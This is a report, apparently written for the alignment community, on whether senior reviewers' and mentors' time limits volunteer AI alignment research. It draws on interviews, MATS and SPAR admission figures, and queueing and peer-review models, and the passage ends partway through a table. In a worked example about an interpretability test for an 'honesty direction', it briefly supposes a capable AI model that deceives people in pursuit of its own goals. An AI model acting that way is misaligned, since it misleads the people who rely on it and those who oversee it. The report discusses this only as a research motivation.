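# Senior reviewer attention as the limit on volunteer alignment research

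## What is volunteer alignment research, and what do senior reviewers do for it?

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and how to tell whether they do. Much of it concerns systems that may eventually exceed human abilities, because people would struggle to notice or correct such systems' mistakes. The work ranges from pure mathematics to experiments on today's language models.

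Volunteer alignment research is alignment work that people do unpaid or part-time, without a job that requires it. People employed at AI companies, universities and nonprofit institutes do most alignment research, but many others want to help. Some experienced researchers believe the field cannot use much more volunteer research, because it has plenty of volunteers but few people able to judge and guide their work.

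### How outsiders contribute

The easiest route is a forum post, though nobody is obliged to read it. LessWrong, a discussion site that hosts much of the field's informal debate, accepts posts from anyone, regardless of credentials, but moderators screen newcomers. Its sister site, the Alignment Forum, is more selective.

Volunteers on part-time mentored projects have more contact with other people. At AI Safety Camp, small teams spend a few months on a research problem with some outside advice. Adam Shimi, who coordinated its mentors, told Chris Leong in *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline* (2021) that participants used to think up the projects themselves, and mentors often had little interest in the results. The organisers decided that mentors should propose the problems and participants should apply to work on them. Remmelt Ellen, another organiser, told Leong that participants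 often picked poor projects and that mentors seldom came back for a second round.

Volunteers also submit papers to workshops, the small specialist meetings that run alongside machine-learning conferences and usually have lower standards for papers than the main conference. Open contests are another option. John Maxwell suggested to Leong a tournament in which one team makes a safety proposal, another tries to break it, and the strongest players advance. Leong replied that the judges might have to be pretty senior, and that senior people's time is valuable. Maxwell then suggested holding a tournament for judges as well.

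Many newcomers choose mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from the numbers inside it. One practical reason, which the AI researcher Richard Ngo pointed out in *AGI safety career advice* (2023), is that outsiders can do this work much more easily than they can study scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise models more capable than their supervisors.

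### What a reviewer does with one experiment

A senior reviewer is a researcher experienced enough to judge, without supervision, whether a piece of alignment work is correct, new and worth pursuing. Suppose a newcomer sends one an interpretability experiment. The newcomer fed a small language model a hundred honest statements and a hundred lies, and recorded the model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer). The newcomer then subtracted the average for the lies from the average for the honest statements, and called the difference an "honesty direction". When the newcomer adds this direction to the activations, the model answers yes to "Are you being honest with me?" in 90 percent of runs, up from 60. The newcomer presents this as a way to make language models honest.

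The reviewer first works out what the author is claiming. The author may claim that the direction exists, that adding it changes the model's answers, and that the changed model is more honest. Only the last claim would interest many people, and the author may not have noticed that it needs separate evidence.

The reviewer next checks the method. The code runs and computes what the author says it computes, but this is weaker evidence of skill than it once was, because an AI coding assistant can write such a script in minutes. The test question is flawed because an honest model and a lying one would both answer yes, so the rise from 60 to 90 percent shows only that the model says yes more often. A random direction of the same size might have had the same effect, and the author did not try one. A better test would ask the model questions with known answers, in a setting that gives it some reason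 to answer falsely, and count the false answers.

Then the reviewer places the work against earlier research. For years, people have steered language models by adding directions to their activations. A reviewer who has followed that literature knows roughly which variants worked and which stopped working in larger models. The newcomer may have missed all of it because they didn't know the right search term.

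Now suppose the author repairs the test and falsehoods drop from 40 percent to 30. The importance of that drop depends on whether a small model prompted to lie resembles a capable model that deceives people in pursuit of its own goals, whether the effect would persist in such a model, and whether a method that takes fewer resources already does better. To judge this, a reviewer needs what researchers call "research taste", the ability to tell which questions and results are worth pursuing.

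Last, the reviewer tells the author what to do next, which might be to run a new test and read three papers, or to drop the project. Advice to drop a project takes more care to write, and an author who has worked on it for two months of evenings may not want to hear it.

Correctness often takes less work to judge than importance because a reviewer can finish checking it. Any competent programmer could run the random-direction control in an afternoon, and two programmers would get the same result. Judging importance requires a forecast about future AI systems, and experts' forecasts differ. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote in a LessWrong discussion under *Review AI Alignment posts to help figure out how to make a proper AI Alignment review* that the technical claims in a piece of alignment work are often uncontroversial, while people disagree sharply about whether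 the work makes progress on alignment at all. Shah guessed at having spent around six months in total debating such disagreements.

Academic reviewers mostly avoid this. According to Shah, they usually judge significance by confirming that a paper addresses a problem the discipline already considers important and doesn't just repeat what others have said. They can then focus on the details. Alignment researchers share such a list of problems only within particular schools of thought, so a reviewer has to argue for a piece's importance from more basic premises or not address it.

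Even the easier checks can take expertise and time. Shah also doubted that typical forum commenters knew enough machine learning to judge the details of a technical paper, and a long proof can occupy a specialist for weeks. The bad test question in the example is an awkward case because the code is right and anyone could reproduce the number, yet the number has no bearing on the claim. Spotting that takes some research experience, but no theory of what alignment ultimately requires.

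How much work a review takes depends heavily on its audience. Shah gave authors feedback privately and estimated that publishing it would take perhaps ten times as much, because strangers need more explanation and Shah would hold a public review to a higher standard. In *Reviews for the Alignment Forum*, Shimi, Collman and Perret publicly reviewed a set of forum posts to find out what peer review for the field might look like. The team behind *An Alignment Journal*, a peer-reviewed journal in preparation in 2026, wants a reviewer of each accepted paper to write a short public summary of its strengths, weaknesses, caveats and relation to earlier work, which the decision to accept doesn't convey on its own.

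### Review, mentorship and selection

Review means judging a finished or proposed piece of work, while mentorship means guiding a person or team repeatedly as they work. A mentor would probably have caught the bad test question in the first week, before the newcomer built a write-up on it, but mentoring takes up the mentor's time every week. Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Leong about a programme with 14 participants. Hubinger gave each of them half an hour a week in the first stage, then halved the group and gave those remaining an hour each in the second. Each stage took about seven hours of Hubinger's time a week, even with a partner organisation handling interviews and logistics.

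Selecting people is a separate task. Someone choosing applicants for a job, a grant or a programme such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, tries to predict what a person will do from references, interviews and past achievements. Evidence about a person can easily conflict with evidence about their work. JJ Hepburn of AI Safety Support, an organisation that advised newcomers, warned Leong against reading too much into how people perform at AI Safety Camp, because a participant may have joined a doomed project that was someone else's idea, or may be the only good person on the team.

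In *EA is vetting-constrained* (2019), Toon Alfrink described a startup that pressed a grantmaker to explain why it had been rejected. The grantmaker admitted that it lacked the expertise to evaluate such projects and relied on the strength of references instead. Good references may well predict good work, but they cannot establish that a particular idea is sound. A programme's rejection rate also doesn't measure how much finished research goes unread.

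### Early statements of the claim

The claim is that senior reviewers' time is the binding constraint on volunteer alignment research, meaning that more of their time would produce more good research, while more of the other inputs, such as volunteers, would not. People were making versions of this argument years before ChatGPT.

Early in 2018 the LessWrong writer Raemon summarised the views of Andrew Critch, founder of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, in *"Taking AI Risk Seriously" (thoughts by Critch)*. Critch had more work than time over the next six months and almost nobody to delegate to, because few people understood both the technical theory and the politics between organisations. Critch warned that it could be hard to get anyone to review an idea seriously. The people a newcomer knows best at each organisation are probably its busiest, so Critch advised asking clever friends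 first, then staff who were neither spokespeople nor heads of research.

Florent Berthet and Oliver Bramford (2018) reached a similar view after interviewing more than 20 people who worked, or hoped to work, on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future). They called the lack of senior talent the field's central bottleneck. Senior researchers did their own research while also supervising juniors, recruiting, helping with grant proposals, meeting policymakers and trying to keep up with one another's work. Evaluating small projects and individuals took a lot of effort. Berthet and Bramford expected the shortage to last no more than three years if the field acted at once, though they described their evidence as largely qualitative and their analysis as subjective.

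Alfrink argued in a post that effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds much alignment work, had billions of dollars and plenty of willing people but too few grantmakers to vet new organisations. Jan Kulveit, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the plainest early statement of the reviewer shortage in a comment under that post. He wrote that for projects in areas such as alignment the scarcest thing was "the time of senior people with domain expertise and good judgement". He argued that hiring more grantmakers would help less than one might expect, because a grantmaker assessing an alignment proposal has to ask an expert. Junior experts would hesitate to endorse anything ambitious or complex, and the experts with the authority to do so were few and busy.

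Another commenter objected that venture capitalists are rarely the leading experts in what they fund. They do well enough by judging things like the strength of the founding team, the commenter said, and many funders in the movement worked the same way. That is a fair reply about grants, where a funder can judge the people, but it helps much less with a finished experiment, because a good team can still write a test question that measures nothing. The commenter allowed that research-heavy projects might need more expertise. The whole exchange was about funding organisations, so it doesn't directly support claims about unpaid research.

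Ngo made a related claim in careers advice in 2023: "Alignment is mentorship-constrained." Ngo thought most of the best researchers and mentors did not yet work on alignment, so a beginner might learn more in an ordinary professor's laboratory, provided the professor welcomed a relevant topic. This advice covers guidance during the work but not who should judge the results. The founders of *An Alignment Journal* describe peer review as a way of using scarce researcher time to sort new ideas, and they think the field gets too little of it because individual reviewers have poor incentives to do it.

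### Rival accounts of the shortage

Writers in this community have blamed many different shortages. *Collection of constraints in EA* (Agarwalla, 2020) gathers posts that name vetting, networks, willingness to take risks, and talent in specific skills. Most such posts are based on one person's experience, and Alfrink opened by asking readers to prove the post wrong.

Some grantmakers responded. Denise Melchin, who managed a fund for projects that support the effective altruism movement itself, commented on the same post that the fund had received fewer applications than expected and could have vetted more. About half the applications were fairly clearly below the bar, and about a quarter were funded. Melchin thought the area lacked mentoring and active outreach to potential applicants. A year later the fund was still getting only about a dozen applications a round. Melchin noted that other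 areas differed, and alignment may well have been one of them. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of alignment work, thought it was "somewhat directionally correct" to blame a shortage of vetting, but too narrow. In Zabel's view, the easy grants were gone, and each new one took more effort to check, advise, refocus or find.

A former alignment researcher told Leong that money was the biggest barrier, while Hepburn suspected that it was not what kept the main organisations small. One anonymous interviewee thought there were too few people. This person estimated that dropping the worst 5 percent of alignment researchers would remove only about ten, whereas $10 billion would fund some 166,000 years of work at $60,000 a year. The field is now far larger than that estimate implies, and the calculation leaves out who would read all the work produced. Leong had been reluctant to contact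 very senior researchers for fear of wasting their time, so the interviews mostly lack their views.

The closest rival explanation is that good ideas are scarce. A contributor to an Effective Altruism Forum thread, *All AGI safety questions welcome (especially basic ones)*, argued that the field was short of people who could identify promising research directions and lead projects, and asked why careers guides kept recommending software engineering when there were already so many talented engineers. A note on Issa Rice's personal wiki, *AI safety technical pipeline does not teach how to start having novel thoughts*, attributes part of the problem to training. Newcomers get reading lists and discussion groups and have to hope original thinking follows, and they may be unable to tell crackpots from geniuses. The note proposes a list of easy open problems, like those supervisors give first-year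 doctoral students.

Somebody with research taste would have to write that list of problems, so the work would still fall to much the same small group of people, but it does change what they should be doing. Logan, a funded researcher Leong interviewed, wanted established researchers to write project proposals for junior ones, so that they would judge a project's importance before the work begins. A senior researcher might spend a week writing a good list of problems that serves dozens of volunteers. A week of careful reviews would reach far fewer, and some of those volunteers would learn only then that they had picked the wrong question.

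## What would make review time the binding constraint?

Whether a senior researcher should spend a week on reviews or on a list of problems depends on what the field is short of. A small model helps to work that out. Suppose that in some period volunteers submit N pieces of work, and that senior reviewers have H hours between them and need h hours for each piece. They have time for H ÷ h pieces, so they review either that many or all N, whichever is smaller. If a share g of the submissions is good, and the reviewers pick what to read at random, then on average

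good work found = g × (the smaller of N and H ÷ h)

Review time is the binding constraint when volunteers produce more submissions (N) than reviewers have time to read (H ÷ h, the available reviewer hours divided by the hours each review takes). Unread work then piles up, so recruiting reviewers raises output and recruiting more volunteers does not. If N is smaller than H ÷ h, reviewers run out of submissions, and output rises only with more volunteers.

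One way to find out which case applies is to add a unit of one input, hold the rest fixed, and see whether output rises. Development economists ask much the same question about national economies. In *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, Santos and Hani describe the most binding constraint as the one whose relief would raise growth most, so identifying it requires comparing inputs. Of the four countries they compare in their study of schooling, Thailand made the least progress in schooling after 1970 but had a huge rise in income per head, while Ghana's schooling expanded and its income stagnated. Four countries prove little, but an input can clearly be scarce and grow a great deal without having been what held output back.

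### An invented example

Suppose volunteers submit 400 pieces of work, of which 20 are good, and assume for now that reviewers always recognise good work when they read it. A full review takes two hours and the senior reviewers have 200 hours, so they read 100 pieces and find five good ones. The other 15 are among the 300 pieces that nobody reads.

| Change | Submissions | Good ones | Reviewed | Good ones found |
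|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 20 | 100 | 5 |
| 400 more of equal quality | 800 | 40 | 100 | 5 |
| 400 more, only 4 of them good | 800 | 24 | 100 | 3 |
| 50 more senior hours | 400 | 20 | 125 | about 6 |
| 5 bad submissions become good | 400 | 25 | 100 | about 6 |

Another 400 submissions of equal quality would only lower each author's chance of a review, from one in four to one in eight. Weaker submissions would do harm by taking review time from better work. Fifty more senior hours would allow 25 more reviews and turn up about one more good submission. Further hours would add good finds at the same rate until the reviewers had 800 hours in total, enough to read all 400 current submissions.

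The last row complicates the claim that review time is the constraint, because improving five submissions helps exactly as much as adding 50 senior hours. Review time can therefore be binding in that more volunteers would not help, even though better volunteers would. A course that turned five bad submissions into good ones would be worth teaching if it took ten senior hours, but not if it took 100.

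The example also depends on reading at random. A quick screen that picked out a more promising hundred would find more good work. The example treats senior hours as fixed too, though some volunteers might be able to review. They may not be able to do much of it. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, asks authors to supply a qualified reviewer with each submission, but by its own count about a fifth of its 2026 submissions came without one (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026, *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*).

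### When reviewers make mistakes

The largest conferences try to review every submission. NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, received 30,709 in 2026. Assuming three reviews per paper and two hours for each proper review, Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that reviewing them all would take 184,000 expert hours. The reviews are still unreliable. In 2014 and again in 2021, the organisers gave a sample of papers to two independent committees. In both years, a paper that one committee accepted had only about an even chance of getting past the other.

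More reviews per paper would help identify good work but would take more reviewer time. In a simulation that Arbuzov and colleagues fitted to those experiments, a paper that ranks between the top 3 and top 10 percent has a 74 percent chance of acceptance with three reviews and 90 percent with eight. The five extra reviews take ten hours per submission, whatever its quality. If each piece of volunteer alignment work needed three reviews, reviewers in the invented example could cover only 33 submissions in their 200 hours and would find fewer than two good ones.

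Review mistakes do more damage when good work is rare. Suppose reviewers approve 90 percent of the good pieces they read and 5 percent of the bad ones. From the original hundred, five of which are good, they approve on average 4.5 good pieces and 4.75 bad ones, so about half of what they approve is bad. If weaker newcomers dilute the pool until only 3 percent is good, the bad share rises to almost two thirds, even though the reviewers are as careful as before. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) derives the same effect for AI systems that generate ideas, check them and then train on whatever passes. As the easy discoveries run out, a once-harmless rate of false approvals can let in errors faster than discoveries.

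### Why replies slow down before capacity runs out

A volunteer who waits two months for comments may conclude that the reviewers have no capacity left. Often they do have some. In the simplest queue, submissions arrive at random times, reviews vary randomly in length, and one reviewer takes them in order. Course notes from Washington University in St. Louis give the formula:

average time in the system = average service time ÷ (1 − share of capacity in use)

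When a reviewer is working at 80 percent of capacity, a submission takes on average five times as long to come back as the review itself takes. At 95 percent it takes 20 times as long, so a two-hour review comes back after 40 working hours, 38 of them spent waiting. Submissions wait because they arrive in bunches. A reviewer who has nothing to read on Monday can't save that time for Thursday, when three submissions arrive together, and the less spare time the reviewer has, the longer each bunch takes to clear.

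Review can cause delays of this sort without limiting output. At 95 percent of capacity, the reviewer still gets to every submission and could get to one more, so by the marginal test the field is short of submissions, even if every author complains about the wait. Waiting also does harm, since an author may spend those weeks building on a mistake. Cutting the load from 95 to 80 percent of capacity means 16 percent fewer submissions but shortens the average turnaround time by three quarters.

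The formula doesn't work when reviewers are at full capacity. In the invented example, the submissions need 800 hours and the reviewers have 200, so the queue would grow without limit and most authors would never hear back. The fate of submissions from a year ago can help distinguish a slow queue from one that reviewers can't keep up with. Reviewers had enough capacity if they eventually got to those submissions, but if they never did, they may have lacked the time or may have looked at the titles and decided not to read further.

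### How overload can feed on itself

The discussion so far has assumed that reviewers' accuracy doesn't affect who submits. Bergstrom and Gross (2025), in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, model what happens when it does. Each author has one paper and a rough private sense of how good it is. Submitting it to a selective journal has a cost c, and publication there is worth v, so an author submits if v times the chance of acceptance is more than c. The journal sees only a noisy review score for each paper and sets its bar to fill a fixed number of places. If v is five times c, authors submit only when they have more than a one-in-five chance of acceptance.

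If reviews become noisier, good papers lose some of their advantage over mediocre ones. If the same authors submitted as before and the least confident still had a one-in-five chance of acceptance, more confident authors would do worse than before and the journal could not fill its places. The journal therefore has to accept papers more readily, which raises the least confident author's chance above one in five. Other authors, who had thought their papers too weak, now find it worth submitting, so noisier review increases the number of submissions.

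Overload, in turn, makes reviews noisier. Editors go to their most accurate reviewers first. When submissions rise, they must either give those reviewers more work or turn to less accurate ones, and accuracy drops either way. Noisier reviews then encourage more submissions, which add to the overload. Bergstrom and Gross don't expect this feedback to continue until every author submits everything, and in the model it normally settles. But it amplifies the effect of whatever started it, such as a rise in the career value of a publication, and it makes a temporary surge in submissions slower to fade.

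Journals that share reviewers request too many reviews, because each gets the full benefit of a review it requests but bears only part of the harm from tiring the reviewer. Mentorship programmes, workshops and employers in alignment may also ask too much of senior people, since they draw on many of the same ones. Resubmission also adds to the load. *A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review* (2023) finds that the reviewing burden closely follows the number of papers just above the acceptance bar, because authors often have to resubmit those many times before a conference accepts them.

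Workshops and contests are closer to the journal in the model than forums are, because they have deadlines and limited places. A forum has no fixed number of places, and a post takes little effort beyond the writing, so few authors hold back and noisier review has few reluctant ones to attract. For workshops and contests, the model also suggests that AI drafting will lower c and so bring in less confident authors, even if review is as accurate as ever. Bergstrom and Gross take the quality of each paper as given, however, so we can't use the model to judge whether AI help also makes the papers better. In the model, noisier review can either improve or worsen what the journal publishes.

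The evidence that load makes reviews noisier is mixed. Tang, Handfield and Garcia (2026), in *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?*, build a separate model on the idea and support it with estimates of review noise at ICLR from 2017 to 2025. In their formula, noise is proportional to w^β, where w is the share of submissions that get a full review and β is how sensitive noise is to load. They mostly set β to 8. At that value, reviewing 10 percent fewer papers cuts noise by 57 percent, which is hard to believe. They concede that the data for calibrating their model are limited. The NeurIPS experiments suggest otherwise. NeurIPS had about five times as many submissions in 2021 as in 2014 and must have reached much further into the pool of reviewers, yet its committees disagreed about as often as before.

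### Which work needs senior time at all

Senior review can be a bottleneck only for work that needs it, and that depends on how much the work costs to check compared with what it costs to produce. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) analyses a worker who can do a task alone or give it to an AI system, check the result, and redo it after finding an error. The same sum works for a senior researcher and a volunteer. If the volunteer's time costs the researcher nothing and the check catches every error, delegating saves time when

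cost of checking ÷ cost of doing it oneself < chance that the volunteer got it right

In the invented example, one submission in 20 is good, so a reviewer who spends two hours on each will spend 40 hours on average to find a good one. Reviewing is therefore worthwhile only if the good submission would have taken the reviewer more than 40 hours to produce alone. If only 3 percent of submissions are good, the average rises to about 67 hours. A senior researcher who could produce something equally useful in a week has little reason to review submissions, except to teach their authors or to find an idea the researcher would never have had. If many senior researchers are in this position, they will seem to lack time for review when they have sensibly chosen to spend it on other work.

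The ratio of review time to production time varies enormously between tasks. A counterexample to a proposed safety method might take a month to find, but a competent student could check it in ten minutes. A proof that a computer can check needs even less human time, though someone still has to judge whether the theorem matters. A researcher can write a new agenda in a weekend, but a reviewer may need days to decide whether it is worth anything, and that takes research taste that few people have. More counterexamples would therefore be welcome even if senior reviewers had no spare time, while more agendas might only add to the backlog.

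Avestimehr and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by modeling a budget. In their simplest case, the expected number of discoveries in a round is the budget divided by the cost of producing and checking one idea, times the chance that the idea is new, valid and accepted. When checking costs far more than producing, cheaper production barely helps. They assume one budget pays for both, as a company's computing budget might. But volunteers can't convert their own spare time into senior researchers' time, so a glut of submissions can last much longer.

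AI is likely to raise the ratio for much of the work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automating a task, while slow feedback and scarce expertise raise the cost of checking the result. Feedback in alignment can be very slow, because some claims are about models that nobody has built. The paper predicts that people will use unchecked work rather than wait for someone to check it. Volunteers might build on forum posts that no expert has read, and there would then be a serious shortage of review without a visible queue.

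### What each shortage would look like

*Constraints Analysis*, a guide from the Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US foreign-aid agency, warns against confusing a shortage of credit with a lack of demand for it. Banks in a poor country may lend little because they have no money, or because bad roads leave firms with nothing worth borrowing for. Subsidised credit would help only in the first case. It is easy to make the same mistake about review time. Senior researchers may read little volunteer work because they have no time, or because they expect to find little of value in it.

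MCC tells such cases apart with four questions from the economists Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner. Is the scarce thing expensive? Does output change when its supply changes? Do people work to get around the shortage? And do the activities that depend on it most do badly while those that need little of it thrive? Most reviewers work unpaid, so a shortage of review time would show up as long waits, or as research that reviewers give up, rather than as high prices. Volunteers who swap reviews would be getting around the shortage. If review time were the constraint, replications and benchmark results, which need little review, would do well, and research agendas, which need a lot, would do badly.

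| If the field is short of | We would expect to see | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Senior review | Good work goes unread, and more senior hours turn up more of it | Reviewers have time to spare, or read more and find nothing |
| Volunteers | Reviewers and mentors wait for work to arrive | Good submissions already go unread |
| Good ideas | Most unread work is competent but unimportant, and a list of problems improves it | A random sample of unread work contains many good pieces |
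| Mentorship | Able people make avoidable mistakes early, and weekly guidance prevents them | Guided projects turn out no better than similar unguided ones |
| Money | Good projects stop when savings run out, and small grants revive them | Funders struggle to find projects worth paying for |
| Grantmakers | Funders have money, and strong applications wait for a decision | Grantmakers have time to assess more applications than they get |
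| Organisers | Willing mentors and able applicants have no programme to join | Well-staffed programmes still leave places empty |

More than one row can be true, and general reports of scarcity don't show which one matters most. Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, gathered what people in the field had written about hiring over the previous three years or so and found a long list of shortages. These included researchers senior enough to mentor others, heads of operations, and grantmakers, of whom there were only 30 to 60 worldwide. But Zurek also found that many research fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. If those programmes lacked only mentors, they would fill every place their mentors could offer. Zurek had been in the field for four months and warned that much of the material came from a few organisations. The material is also mostly about whom employers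 want to hire, with little about the value of research that volunteers have already finished.

A more direct test would be to have senior reviewers read 50 randomly chosen unread submissions, which would take 100 hours at two hours each. If 5 percent of unread work is good, as in the invented example, the chance that the sample contains no good work is only about 8 percent. Finding two or three good pieces would support the case for more review, while finding none would suggest that the reviewers had been right not to look.

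## Do mentorship programmes run short of mentors or of applicants?

Mentorship programmes can help show whether senior time is in short supply, because they count applicants, admissions and sometimes offers to mentor. MATS pays its fellows and expects most of them to work 40 hours a week, so they aren't volunteers as this report uses the term. But its mentors belong to the same small group of experienced researchers that volunteers would like to reach. SPAR (the Supervised Program for Alignment Research) and AI Safety Camp are remote, part-time and mostly unpaid, so they are closer to the volunteer research this report covers.

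### What employers told MATS

Much of the case for a shortage of mentors comes from interviews that John Teichman of MATS Research held with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. MATS used its knowledge of the field to choose the organisations, aiming for a mix of funders, think tanks, AI companies, nonprofits, for-profit safety firms and government bodies. Most of the interviews were about technical work.

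Teichman concluded that technical organisations have too few people who can supervise others. A senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before the mentoring gets worse, so an organisation with money to spare may still be unable to take on a beginner. It instead hires people who need little supervision, and it finds them more through past work together or a trusted colleague's recommendation than through publications and interviews. Some employers thought that even a three-month fellowship was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision.

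Some of the larger organisations interviewed were exceptions. They could supervise more people, but internal rules fixed their headcount. Teichman also calls the report a synthesis of impressions and doesn't say how many of the 23 named supervision as their main problem. MATS has a stake in the answer, since it trains junior researchers and supplies the kind of reference that employers trust.

Employing someone takes more supervision than mentoring a volunteer. A manager is responsible for a junior employee's output all week, while a mentor might spend an hour a week with a volunteer. So an organisation could be unable to supervise another employee even though its researchers had time for several volunteers.

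### MATS turned away applicants and mentors alike

Ryan Kidd (2025), one of the two executive directors of MATS, gave its admission rates in the discussion under *AI safety undervalues founders*. MATS accepted 33 percent of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications, and 4.3 percent in summer 2025, or about 7 percent of those who completed every stage. It accepted every mentor applicant in summer 2022 but 27 percent for winter 2026. The rate for applicants to the programme rose slightly to 5.7 percent in summer 2026, when 126 of 2,203 got offers, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*.

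A shortage of mentors would lower the acceptance rate, but the rate could also fall for other reasons. Applying to MATS takes one or two hours, so people with only a slight chance may try anyway. Pivotal, a similar fellowship, accepts about 3 percent of its applicants and says comparable programmes accept 1 to 5 percent, but one person may apply to several programmes and be rejected by each.

Money could also be the limit. In autumn 2026 each MATS fellow gets a stipend of $5,000 a month and a computing budget of $8,000 a month. That comes to about $30,000 over the ten weeks, not counting housing, meals and travel. The mentor contributes at least ten hours over the same period. If MATS lost half its funding, its acceptance rate would fall even if every mentor stayed.

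The figures for mentors are harder to reconcile with a simple shortage. Kidd reported that mentor applications were growing faster than fellow applications, at 2.2-fold a year compared with 1.8-fold, while what Kidd called deployed research talent was growing only 1.25-fold. If the 27 percent acceptance rate applied to a cohort with 100 mentors, MATS would have turned away about 270 mentor applicants. In summer 2026 MATS had about 100 mentors for 120 fellows, and it then added a third cohort each year.

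So if MATS is short of mentors, it must be short of mentors it considers good enough. It leaves much of that judgement to a committee of experts, whose choices depend partly on which research they think matters. One researcher complained under Kidd's post that MATS had dropped nearly all its mentors who worked on the real problems of technical alignment, in favour of people working on easy and useless ones. Kidd replied that this referred to two mentors, that both did important research, and that the decision had been tough. The critic then praised MATS as the best-run organisation they had come across, but didn't withdraw the complaint about its priorities. Shah had described the same sort of disagreement about finished work.

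Good mentors are also hard to identify in advance. Kidd recalled that when MATS first approached Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, Nanda had relatively few papers and little mentoring experience. By 2026 he had worked with about 60 MATS fellows. We can't tell from one success how many of the rejected mentors would have done well. MATS could test this by matching a few of them with applicants from its waiting list, then having someone compare their projects with those of accepted mentors without knowing which were which.

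### How many more fellows did the mentors want?

Most rejections don't show that a programme is short of places. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) sorts rejected applicants into four groups: near misses, who would have got in if there had been room; people who need more training; people who applied to the wrong track; and long shots. Only the near misses would gain much from an extra mentor, but an acceptance rate doesn't distinguish them from the other groups.

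The summer 2026 records show that MATS mentors considered 804 applicants and ranked 189, of whom 126 got offers and 63 went on the waiting list. Those 63 are a rough count of the near misses. If the mentors ranked everyone they wanted, more places could have enlarged the cohort by half before MATS ran out of such applicants. The true number of near misses is probably higher, because a mentor with one place has little reason to rank ten people, and an earlier scoring stage had removed 1,187 applicants before any mentor saw them.

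The shortage may be worse in some kinds of research than in others. Among ranked applicants who listed theory as an interest, 48 percent got an offer, compared with 73 percent of those who listed empirical work. Applicants could list several interests, so the comparison is loose. Still, one commenter under Kidd's post, who had no technical background, reported great difficulty finding a mentor who would let someone simply think and write about intelligence. Most mentors seemed to want help testing specific hypotheses.

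People who know MATS well also disagree about whether its fellows are getting better. A commenter who hires for Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation that runs LessWrong, thought it obvious that the median fellow had got worse over several cohorts. The commenter said that half of recent fellows couldn't explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Kidd disputed the decline, pointing to rising mentor ratings, job placements and coding-test scores, but agreed that more and more mentors look mainly for skill at carrying out research. Someone who had been in both the fourth and eighth cohorts guessed that quality had slipped slightly, though the fourth had more very weak people.

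Another commenter suggested a plausible reason, which is that the early cohorts drew on people who had been interested in AI safety for years, and many of them have now been through the programme. If so, MATS's acceptance rate could keep falling as more good programmers apply, even while it runs low on applicants who have thought hard about alignment.

### The part-time programmes

SPAR is a better test than MATS because it doesn't pay its participants a stipend or house them, so an extra place costs it little. Mentors propose projects and decide how many mentees to take, if any. SPAR asks mentors for 2 to 10 hours a week over three months and usually wants them to have the research experience of a late-stage PhD student or a MATS scholar.

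SPAR had 18 projects in its first wave. It offered 46 in spring 2025, more than 80 that autumn and 137 in spring 2026, so the number nearly tripled in a year. Part of the growth was outside alignment. More than 30 of the autumn projects were in AI policy, and the programme added biosecurity the following spring.

SPAR's autumn 2025 round had 309 mentees, or about four per project, according to Kairos, the organisation that runs SPAR. SPAR's *Advice for applying* says that people who applied to one or two projects in that round had a 13 percent chance of getting into at least one, and people who applied to six to ten had a 33 percent chance. Unless many people applied to more than ten projects, those rates imply between about 900 and 2,400 applicants. SPAR adds that mentors often have more strong applicants than places.

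This is better evidence that mentor time is scarce than anything in the MATS figures. SPAR's mentors set their own number of places, so when they leave out strong applicants, the most likely reason is that they don't want to supervise more people. But the supply of projects tripled in a year, which would be unlikely if the mentors were a fixed pool of overstretched experts.

Both can be true if many of the new mentors are fairly junior. A MATS scholar may have spent only a few months on alignment research. Such a mentor could probably catch a bad test question but might not know whether the corrected experiment was worth running. Demand is also very uneven. The most popular project in autumn 2025 drew 249 applications and the least popular drew five. SPAR notes that well-known mentors and organisations attract the most applicants, so applicants may be competing for particular people while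 other mentors have very few to choose from.

AI Safety Camp depends even less on senior people. A project lead now proposes a project, picks a team and guides the work, spending at least ten hours a week on it. The camp considers people qualified to lead a research project if they are a year into a PhD or have completed an AI safety research programme or internship. The organisers no longer have to find an established mentor for every team, which they struggled to do throughout the camp's early years.

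They still have to judge the proposals. In 2024 two staff ran a camp with 159 participants and gave individual feedback on every proposal they received. AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* calls that feedback "the biggest bottleneck in our system" and asks readers to help with it. Here the shortage was one of review, but it was review of proposals from people who wanted to run a project in the camp, before the work had started.

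A modest sum would have eased this constraint. While raising money for its 2026 camp, AI Safety Camp estimated that $40,000 would pay for 25 projects, and that $70,000 would pay for 35 and a third organiser to help evaluate technical proposals. Each extra project would have cost about $3,000. The camp went ahead with at least 27 projects, including a YouTube channel, a study of markets for computing permits and an attempt to find recurring circuits inside language models. Two or three organisers are unlikely to be experts in all of these subjects.

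Even small sums have been hard to raise. In *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, Ellen appealed for $90,000 for the next camp. With 41 days left, the appeal had raised nothing on the site, even though another funder had promised to match every dollar. Donors often give late, and some may object to the camp's support for campaigns to stop AI development. Still, the appeal shows that a programme can have willing project leads and eager participants but be unsure whether it can pay the people who connect them.

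### How much mentoring does a participant get?

This rough comparison uses the programmes' own figures. The last column shows the time each programme asks of a mentor or lead, divided by the number of people they guide, assuming one mentor or lead per project.

| Programme | Participants | Mentors or projects | Time asked per week | Time per participant per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | 120 | 100 mentors | At least 1 hour per fellow | At least 1 hour |
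| SPAR, autumn 2025 | 309 | 80 projects | 2 to 10 hours per mentor | About 0.5 to 2.6 hours |
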